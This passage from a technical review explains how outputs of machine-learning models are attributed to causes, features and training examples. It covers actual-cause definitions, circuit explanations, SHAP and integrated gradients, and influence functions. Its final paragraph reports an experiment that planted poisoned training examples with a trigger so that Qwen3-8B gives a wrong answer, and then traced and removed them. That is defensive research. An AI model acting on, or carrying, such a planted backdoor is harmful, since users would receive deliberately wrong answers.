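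Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed the most influential repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. In all three versions, a set of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really happened.
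2. Giving the variables different values would have prevented the outcome, under some permitted setting of the other variables.
3. No smaller part of the set meets conditions 1 and 2.

The versions differ in what condition 2 permits. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, we may imagine other variables at values they never had, provided that the outcome still occurs in the imagined situation when the suspected cause keeps its actual value. The exact requirement is stricter than this, and the 2005 revision tightened it. In the 2015 version, we may hold other variables only at their actual values.

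This changes the result for the museum example. Under the older versions, we can imagine that B was missing. The answer then depends on A, so A is a cause, and B is a cause by the same argument. Under the 2015 version, B has to stay present unless it belongs to the suspected cause, so deleting A alone doesn't change the answer. Only the pair {A, B} meets condition 2, so the pair is the cause and each document is only part of a cause. All three versions give the same result for AND, since each document passes the but-for test.

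Halpern concedes that the older versions arguably have an advantage in calling A and B each a cause, but he sees it as a strength of his own version that it distinguishes OR from AND. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that his version draws the distinction the wrong way round. On that paper's account, the pair is the cause in the AND case, because the mechanism needed both. In the OR case the cause is A or B, and nothing determines which.

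| Method | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | A is a cause, B is a cause | A is a cause, B is a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | the pair is the cause | A is a cause, B is a cause |
| *What caused what?* | A or B, undetermined | the pair is the cause |

These people agree about what would happen if a document were deleted, but they are answering different questions. If we ask what must be removed to change the answer, we get the pair for OR and either document for AND, as in the 2015 version. If we ask what would have been enough to produce the answer, we get either document for OR and the pair for AND. The older versions are close to a third test, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set. Halpern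 (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a definition based on Wright's test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl one under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples. Wright's test is attractive for a court because if two arsonists each lit a sufficient fire, it counts both fires as causes, so neither arsonist can escape liability by blaming the other.

The drawback of the older versions is that they count some odd things as causes. Suppose the search fetches C, which states the year, and A, which dates the museum from the bridge, but fails to fetch B. A is useless without B, but the 2001 version still counts it as a cause because we can imagine B present and C missing. Halpern's example of a prisoner and two guns has the same structure. The 2005 revision fixed that case but not others. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and we add a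 third candidate for whom nobody votes, the two people who voted for the runner-up become causes of the winner's victory. Neither problem arises in the 2015 version.

Sometimes the backup never takes effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, yet most people would say that her throw broke it and Billy's didn't. The 2015 version gives the same result. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we may hold that fact fixed when we imagine Suzy not throwing, and the bottle then survives.

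The argument needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hit. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, the case is an ordinary OR and the pair of throws is the cause. If our chatbot read A first and stopped looking once it had the year, A alone should count as the cause. But an experimenter who only deletes documents will see the same results as for a chatbot that used both. To tell the two chatbots apart, the experimenter has to observe or change what happens between the documents and the answer.

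Halpern extends this point with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. Under his definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause. If we add variables for whether the fire came from the lightning only, the match only or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause separately. If we add only the variable for "match without lightning", the lightning is the only cause. He regards this as a merit, because the choice of variables expresses what the person asking cares about. A neural network's wiring is a matter of fact, but researchers still choose whether to describe it in terms of neurons, attention heads or whole layers, and that choice may change what counts as the cause.

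Whether an answer satisfies the person asking is a separate question. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl make explanation depend on what someone already knows. If someone knows that at least one of two arsonists lit a match, and that one match was enough to start the fire, then "arsonist 1 did it" and "arsonist 2 did it" would each be an explanation for her. If the fire had needed both matches, she would already know that both men lit one, and there would be nothing left to explain. A good explanation in this sense can leave out a source that was just as much involved.

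### Three perfect explanations of one network

The same tie can occur between explanations of a network's internal workings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that should give the same answers as the network to certain questions. An interpretability task then has three parts: the questions and how much weight each one gets (μ), the explanations that researchers are willing to consider (*E*), and a measure of error (*D*). The error of an explanation *e* is the weighted average over the questions *q*:

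*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in *E* has the lowest error.

The paper's example is a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so the output always equals X. The possible explanations are circuits, meaning subsets of the internal nodes: neither, A alone, B alone, or both. A circuit's prediction is the output when every node outside the circuit is held at 0. If the circuit is {A}, for instance, B stays at 0 whatever anyone tries to set it to, so it has no effect on the output.

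| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose researchers ask only what the network outputs for each input (the first two columns). The empty circuit is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is the probability that X is 1. The other three circuits have no error, so three explanations fit perfectly and the task is not identifiable.

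Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here that rule excludes {A, B}, the only circuit that includes both pathways, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Interventions on single nodes do distinguish {A, B} from the smaller circuits. When X is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} ignores A and predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 produces the same error in {A}. If X is 0 half the time and a quarter of the questions force B to 1, the error of {A} is at least 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Only {A, B} has no error on the longer list of questions.

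Removing a node is also informative here. When X is 1 and we force A to 0, the network still outputs 1, while the circuit {A} predicts 0. A leave-one-out effect of zero seemed uninformative for the museum documents, but it is enough to reject an explanation that predicts a change.

Adding questions can't make a rejected explanation fit again. An explanation that is exactly right on the longer list of questions must also be exactly right on the shorter one, so the number of perfect fits can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. For the same reason, removing questions can't make a task identifiable. This reasoning assumes that some explanation in *E* is exactly right. If all of them are wrong to some degree, a new question can change which one is best or create a tie.

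Researchers could also get a single answer by considering fewer explanations. If they excluded {B} and {A, B}, {A} would easily be the best explanation, but only because they had excluded those two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state such restrictions as assumptions and report every explanation that fits instead of picking one. It also acknowledges that its example is easy because we know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways. Finding those interventions is an open problem in a large network, where a second pathway may operate only on some inputs.

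The extra questions establish how the network is built, but we still have to choose a definition of "cause" before we can name *the* cause of a particular output of 1.

### What it costs to search the combinations

A researcher can find one set of sources whose removal changes the output by deleting every source, then putting them back one at a time and removing again any that restore the original output. This takes only about one run per source, as long as adding a source never turns the original output into a different one. If the output depends on (A AND B) OR C, putting the sources back in alphabetical order leaves B and C deleted. Starting with B instead leaves A and C deleted. Both results are correct, and which one the researcher reports depends on the order she happened to use.

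Finding all such sets is much harder. Ten documents have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 subsets, few enough for a developer to test, but twenty have over a million. Limiting the tests to small groups helps only if there are few backup sources. A hundred sources form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and testing them all would still miss the sources of a fact that four documents state.

The Halpern-Pearl definition requires more checking, because each variable can be part of the suspected cause, held at its actual value, or left to respond. With *n* variables, there are up to 3<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Halpern proved that under the 2015 version, even checking whether one given variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

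Recent algorithms save time by ruling out many cases at once. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works backwards from the outcome. It computes which combinations of values would be compatible with a different outcome, then looks up each suspected cause among them without trying out its alternative values. The method provably finds every actual cause and nothing else. In the worst case, the work still grows as 3 to the power of the number of variables that can affect the outcome. In tests on random models with yes-or-no variables, the method was practical with up to 15 variables.

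*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) handles larger problems, and does so for predictions from trained neural networks. The user supplies a causal model of how the inputs affect each other, for example that high expenses can lead to negative cash flow. The algorithm calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for whole groups of cases, and discards a group if the bounds show the prediction can't change. With a limit of three minutes per run, it finished every run with up to 28 input variables, or about 23 trillion cases. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables and all of them did at 34, while plain enumeration failed at 22.

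Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7 per cent found several minimal causes, 13 per cent found exactly one, and 18.3 per cent found none. Strobel and colleagues generated these causal models at random from AND and OR rules, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. With ten input variables, increasing the neural network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the running time. The running time depends mainly on the number of candidate sources, so searching a handful of documents is much faster than searching thousands of internal components.

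A search for causes can handle more variables if it uses information about how they are connected. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) looks for causes among the variables that feed directly into the outcome, then among those that feed into them, and so on. The exact version of this method was tested on a model of ten attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. The model has more than 100 variables, and the method found every cause in about 1.2 seconds. Each step was small because each variable had few direct inputs. A unit in a neural network may take input from thousands of others, which could make even a single step too large to compute.

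The method also depends on having the right diagram. Reyd and colleagues tested it on 300 small random models. When they added false connections, it took longer but still found every cause. When they removed up to one true connection per variable, it got the complete set right for only 40 per cent of the models.

They also offer an approximate search that keeps only the most promising combinations at each step. On the same 300 models, one setting of this search took a median of 200 model runs, compared with 1,342 for the full search, and got the complete set of causes right for 63 per cent of the models. Unlike most exact methods, the approximate search can handle variables with more than two values and outcomes that vary by chance, as a chatbot's answers do.

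A complete list of causes may be too long to use. Strobel and colleagues applied their algorithm to a network that flags households receiving US food assistance for review of possible errors in their benefits. The algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds per household and found a median of 23 separate causes for each decision. When they ignored the causal links between the inputs, the median number of causes rose to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the causes were spurious.

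## What do importance scores for input features establish?

The usual way to explain a prediction from a table of data, such as a loan decision, is to give each input feature a single number. This is much shorter than a list of 23 causes, which few people would read. Each number is a share of the difference between the model's output and its output at some point of comparison. People tend to read the number as a forecast of what would happen if the feature changed, but often it can't be used that way.

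### Dividing up a difference

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and integrated gradients, both from 2017, are two of the best-known scoring methods. SHAP scores are Shapley values with the input features as the sources, so each score is a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival. A model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP fills in the missing values. In the common version, *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their actual values and the others take values from reference data, such as the training set.

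Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*. Along the way it adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature:

IG<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [ ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> at the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

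Both methods satisfy *completeness*, which requires the scores to sum to the change from the baseline:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> φ<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

SHAP uses the average output over the reference data in place of *f*(*x*′). If a loan model's output is 0.7 for an applicant and averages 0.5 over the reference data, the importance scores for her features must add up to 0.2.

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how a method divides it among the features. For example, the model *x*<sub>1</sub>² × *x*<sub>2</sub> outputs 0 at a baseline where both features are 0, and 1 at an input where both are 1. SHAP gives each feature 1/2, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second, because the output is twice as sensitive to the first all along the path from baseline to input.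 Such differences are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

### One score for two opposite behaviours

Suppose a lender's model has a single input, the number of credit cards an applicant holds. Let *x* be that number divided by three, and let the baseline be no cards. Here are two models the lender might be using:

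*f*(*x*) = *x*  and  *g*(*x*) = 4*x* − 3*x*²

| Credit cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| *f*(*x*) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| *g*(*x*) | 0 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |

For an applicant with three cards, both models output 1, up from 0 at the baseline. Only one feature can receive credit for that change, so completeness requires its score to be 1 in both models, whichever method the lender uses. But at *x* = 1, *f* has a slope of 1 and *g* has a slope of −2. A fourth card would help this applicant under *f*, while under *g* it would return her to the output she would get with no cards.

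Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. If a model adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term, so we can bend every term the way *g* is bent without changing any of the scores.

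The theorem also requires a class of possible models rich enough that, whatever a model does near the input, the class contains others that behave differently there but have the same scores, because their behaviour elsewhere offsets the effect on the scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Finally, the question must concern only the model's behaviour near the input, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood.

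Under these assumptions, the scores can be useless for telling how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a result about hypothesis tests. Imagine an auditor who sees only the scores and has to say whether the output is rising or falling. Her sensitivity is the probability that she says "rising" when it is rising, and her specificity is the probability that she says "falling" when it is falling. In the worst case,

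sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The auditor sees a score of 1 for either credit card model, so she must say "rising" equally often for both. If she says it with probability *p*, she is right about *f* with probability *p* and right about *g* with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1. Someone who ignores the scores and says "rising" with probability *p* gets the same total, so the auditor does no better than guessing.

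This worst-case result doesn't estimate how many real models behave like *g*. It depends on how little the auditor knows about the model. If she knew that the model was a straight line, she could read the slope off the score. If she knew only that the slope changes by at most *M* for each unit of *x*, she could still put limits on it. The score of 1 is the average slope between 0 and 1, so the slope at *x* = 1 must be within *M*/2 of 1. For any *M* below 2, she could be sure that the output was rising there. For *g*, *M* is 6, so the slope could be anywhere from −2 to 4, and it is actually −2.

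Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove conditions under which several explanation methods are or are not informative. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself tells us. SHAP scores are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but they are if the tree's depth is limited enough. Gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but they are if the function's slopes and curvature are small. They conclude that the problem is less the particular methods than the use of a few numbers to explain an arbitrarily complex function.

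A score of zero can be misleading too. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 whenever A is yes. When A is no, it outputs 0 if B is yes and 4 if B is no. When both are yes, A alone guarantees the output, and changing B would do nothing. Suppose also that the reference data contains all four combinations equally often, so the average output is 1.5. Revealing A before B lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, while revealing A after B raises it from 0.5 to 1. SHAP averages these two contributions, so A's score is 0 and B's is −0.5, the entire difference between the model's output and the average.

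The numbers in this example are correct Shapley values. The second feature matters when the first is "no", and SHAP averages over those cases too. But anyone who takes a score of 0 to mean "this made no difference here" will mistake which of the two features mattered. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives other misleading SHAP scores, including some for regression models with continuous inputs and outputs.

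### Ranking features that carry the same information

People who use importance scores often look only at which feature ranks highest. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons, and might take them from a SHAP ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers a credit model whose inputs include income and the ratio of debt to income. These features are collinear (strongly correlated), so a model can predict about equally well by relying mainly on either. If the lender retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed, the top reason may change from one to the other.

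Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can meet three requirements at once:

- **Faithful.** The ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
- **Stable.** It is the same ranking for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete.** It puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with scores summing to a total.)

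The proof relies on the *Rashomon property*. A class of models has this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first has a higher importance score in one model and the second has a higher score in another model that is about equally good. Suppose a ranking meets all three requirements. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say income above the debt ratio. Because it is stable, it does so for every model. But the debt ratio has the higher score in some model, and a faithful ranking of that model has to put the debt ratio above income, which is a contradiction. Ranking the debt ratio above income leads to a contradiction in the same way.

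Correlation alone doesn't guarantee the Rashomon property, even though the paper's subtitle mentions only collinearity. In simulations where two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome, pairs of training runs disagreed about which was more important roughly half the time. When the correlation was 0.5 or 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between the effects, which averaged 1, ended the disagreement. At a correlation of 0.9, the paper's results conflict. The same difference ended the disagreement in one experiment, but in another the runs still disagreed 48 per cent of the time.

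Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They explain how it arises in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree uses income, it also accounts for much of what the debt ratio could have explained, so later trees are less likely to use the debt ratio. Their formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the trees will use the leading feature 5.3 times as often as the other. In experiments, the trees used it only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on their depth. The formula is therefore a rough guide at best, but the impossibility proof doesn't depend on it.

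They propose giving up completeness and reporting ties. Their method, DASH, trains *M* models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's SHAP scores over all of them. If the two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value as *M* grows. Two averages will almost never be exactly equal, so they test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce:

*Z* = |average difference between the two scores| / (standard deviation of the difference / √*M*)

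A *Z* below 1.96 counts as a tie. With only a few models, however, a low *Z* may mean the test was too weak to detect a real difference. Caraker and colleagues describe the five-model version as a quick screen. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of two measurements of tumour size still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time with 25 models, and stopped flipping only with 50.

None of this makes the scores of a single fixed model uncertain. A ranking of those scores can be both faithful and complete, and it is unstable only in the sense that a different model would have a different ranking. If a particular model refused someone a loan, an equally good model might have relied on her debt ratio, but that doesn't mean this one did.

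Averaging scores over retrained models could even give the borrower a false reason. Lasso, a form of regression, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and give the rest a weight of zero. If the lender's model kept income, the debt ratio played no part in the refusal, but the average would still score the two equally. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a kind of model generally learns, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend its own scores, with a warning. Yet the notice they suggest for refused borrowers names both features as joint reasons. Naming both would suit a researcher who wants to know which features predict default, since the choice between the two was arbitrary, but the borrower is asking about the model that refused her.

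### The model, the data and the world

Even for a fixed model, a feature's importance score depends on how the method fills in the features it treats as absent. The method can draw their values from the reference data regardless of the values of the present features (the *interventional* choice), or draw only values that tend to occur with those of the present features (the *conditional* choice). Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices give the same scores when the features are independent and generally give different scores otherwise.

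Suppose a model outputs an applicant's income and ignores her rent. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the applicant is at 1 on both. Under the interventional choice, income scores 1 and rent scores 0. Under the conditional choice, knowing only her rent raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, so rent contributes 0.8 when it is considered first and nothing when it is considered after income. Rent therefore scores the average, 0.4, even though the model ignores it, and income scores 0.6.

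Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional choice is right because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the application. Interventional scores are true to the model, which suits a lender explaining its own decisions, while conditional scores are true to the data, which may suit a biologist who cares more about the genes than about the model. But the interventional choice creates unrealistic inputs, such as a very high income with a very low rent, and a model's output on inputs unlike its training data may mean little.

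Neither kind of score measures a feature's effect in the world. A weather model may rely heavily on a barometer reading, so changing the reading would change the forecast, but it wouldn't change the weather. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort out such cases by asking what it would mean for a feature *not* to matter. Their answers include the following:

| Question | The feature does not matter if |
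|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | changing it alone never changes the model's output |
| Is it associated with the outcome? | the outcome is statistically independent of it |
| Does it add information? | the outcome is independent of it once all the other features are known |
| Does it improve prediction? | the best achievable error is the same without it |
| Does it affect the outcome? | intervening on it leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged |

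The barometer matters by the first two standards but not by the last. Confusing these standards can have serious consequences when someone checks a model for discrimination. If a lender removes ethnicity from the inputs, an interventional SHAP score for ethnicity would be zero because the model no longer uses it. Approvals can still differ between ethnic groups, because other inputs, such as postcode, correlate with ethnicity. A score of zero therefore can't establish demographic parity, a common definition of fairness that requires the model's output to be independent of the protected attribute.

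An applicant deciding what to do next may want to know how a raise would affect the lender's decision. If she gets one, she may also pay off some of her debt, so two of the model's inputs would change. The raise's effect on the decision includes both changes, but the interventional score for income treats her debt as unrelated to her income.

An image model's inputs are pixels, but people care about features that span many pixels. A doctor using a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays, for example, would want to know whether it responded to fluid in the lung. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that changing one background pixel may not change the prediction, even if replacing the whole background would. They also describe how a feature can appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a disease causes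 two visible signs, and the model responds to the pixels of only one. The other sign will still be correlated with the model's output, because the disease causes both.

Sani and colleagues use an algorithm that infers causal links from patterns of statistical independence and allows for unrecorded common causes. It needs only the model's outputs and a set of labelled images, but it can't always determine the direction of a link. They show that when there is an unrecorded common cause, a causal version of the Shapley value can be zero for a feature that does affect the output.

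### Asking a narrower question

Anyone who reports scores can at least state the baseline. In the credit card example, the applicant with three cards scores 1 under *g* when the baseline is no cards, 0 when it is one card and −1/3 when it is two. All three scores are correct, because each is relative to a different baseline applicant. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for publishing such scores, which includes stating the baseline and how absent features are filled in.

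Scoring features over a range of similar inputs can separate features that the usual methods leave tied. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with three inputs that outputs 1 if *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> > 1 and 0 otherwise, so it never uses the third. When the actual input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), swapping in baseline values never changes the output, so the first and third features can both score 0. The paper's method instead uses a neighbourhood of similar inputs to estimate the probability that changing a feature is both necessary and sufficient for the output to change. The third feature still scores 0, but the first can score higher because changing it alters the output for some nearby inputs. The scores depend on which inputs count as nearby and how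 large a change counts, and the method chooses both to maximise that probability.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. The applicant can find out what a fourth credit card would do by running the model once more, which gives 4/3 if the model is *f* and 0 if it is *g*. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs of this kind can outperform many of the more complex scoring methods.

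Direct testing takes many more model runs when the question covers many features at once, because there are so many combinations to try. If the features are continuous, a model could in principle output anything at the untested points between tested ones. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations of the same model. They suggest that lenders and others who must explain decisions also provide information about how stable the model is. If an applicant knew how sharply the output could change, even a few tests would tell her something about the cases she hadn't tried.

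## Can an output be traced to particular training examples?

A lender can quickly rerun its finished model to see how a fourth credit card would change the output. Testing the effect of a training example means retraining the model without it, which is slow even for a small model. If an image classifier takes three minutes to train on 50,000 images, retraining it without each image in turn would take about 104 days. Doing the same for a large language model is infeasible.

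Cost is not the only difficulty. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If a model retrained without a certain web page answers differently, the cause may be the missing page or the new random draws. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any forecast about a retrained model into two parts:

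average of (forecast − output)² = (forecast − average output)² + variance of the output

A better forecasting method can reduce only the squared difference between the forecast and the average output. The variance comes from chance in training, and nothing in the data explains it.

Researchers can average over many retrained models to see how an example generally affects the models a training procedure produces. They can also fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only the data changes, and ask how one particular model would have differed. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. A novelist who suspects that a company's model learned from her books is asking about that particular model, as the refused borrower was.

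### From a small reweighting to a change in loss

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) borrows influence functions from statistics, where they measure how sensitive an estimate is to single observations. The method calculates how the trained model would shift if one training example counted very slightly more than the others, which avoids removing the example and retraining.

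Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* when the model's weights are θ. Training finds the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss over all *n* examples. Now add a small multiple of the loss on *z*, ε × *L*(*z*, θ), to that average.

1. At θ̂ the average loss has a slope of zero in every direction, because θ̂ is its minimum. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. So θ̂ is no longer the minimum.
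2. The weights move by some amount Δ until the slopes cancel. Over a short distance, the slope of the average loss changes by *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves. Setting *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) to zero gives Δ = −ε*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
3. The loss on a test example changes by its own gradient multiplied by Δ.

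Dividing by ε gives the influence of *z* on the test example:

influence = −∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>, θ̂)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

Removing *z* takes away its 1/*n* share of the average, so ε = −1/*n* and the predicted change in the test loss is −influence/*n*. If the influence is negative, the example helped, and the test loss should rise without it.

We can check the method on a "model" that is a single number, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss is half the squared distance, so θ̂ is 4, *H* is 1, and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will move the average by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5, but the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted shift is too small because the formula treats removing a quarter of the data as a tiny change. With 1,000 values, the predicted shift would be 0.1 per cent too small.

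In the formula, the gradient for the training example shows which way that example pulls the weights. It tends to be large when the model fits the example badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The gradient for the test example shows which weights matter to the output. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. A single example can push the weights a long way in a direction that barely raises the loss on the rest of the data.

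The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. They approximate *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>) once for each test example and then need only one multiplication per training example. They tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified digit.

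### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss has the shape of a single bowl. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because their loss has many minima and developers often stop training before reaching one. The loss may then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and the Hessian may have no inverse.

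The usual remedy, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, is to replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*. *G* approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, and the small constant λ, called damping, ensures that the sum can be inverted. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of the gap and are not calculation errors. First, influence functions describe a shift that starts from the finished weights, whereas retraining starts from scratch. Second, damping penalizes large moves away from those weights. Third, if the network had not finished training, further training would have changed it even with no example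 removed, and the estimates leave that change out. The other two parts are errors that come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving the equations only approximately.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights θ that minimize

average difference from the trained model's predictions − ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ<sub>trained</sub>‖²

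It makes the trained model a little worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the effects of deleting examples, measured in three ways, in networks trained on handwritten digits. The figures are rank correlations, so 0 means no relation.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
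|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is clear. Influence estimates were useless for predicting what a network trained from scratch without the example would do. They predicted the PBRF much better, which is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore used the PBRF as its target for language models. A high score in such work means that the finished model is sensitive to the example, but the model might have given the same answer if it had never seen it.

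### Different questions, different rankings

Accurate methods can still disagree if they estimate different quantities (estimands). *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that anyone reporting an influence should state which behaviour they measured, what they changed about the example, and how they assumed the model would respond to the change. Together these choices determine the estimand.

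To show that the choices matter even without approximation error, they used a clothing-image classifier whose loss has a single minimum, which let them compute the effects exactly. The ranking of training examples changed significantly when they measured the model's raw score for a class instead of its loss, or when they removed an example instead of giving it more weight. The ranking for a single further training step was almost unrelated to the ranking for training all the way to a new minimum.

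The choice of behaviour also determined which of two methods scored higher in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They gave 20 per cent of the images in a training set wrong labels and used each method to try to find the mislabelled images. TracIn multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples at several points during training and adds up the results. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian. On the measure they used, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.2. When the behaviour was the loss on correctly labelled images, TracIn scored 0.35 and LiSSA 0.54. When it was the raw score for the correct class, TracIn rose to 0.60 and LiSSA fell to 0.42.

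Researchers planted training examples that taught the language model Qwen3-8B to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The attack worked 80.9 per cent of the time. TracIn ranked the planted examples most accurately when it measured the model's score for the specific wrong answer, reaching 0.87, compared with 0.48 when it measured the loss over the whole response. When the researchers removed the top tenth of examples in the better ranking and retrained the model, the attack's success rate fell to about 5 per cent, with little effect on other answers. This is good evidence that TracIn had found causes of the behaviour, but the test involved a large group of examples planted to produce a single effect.

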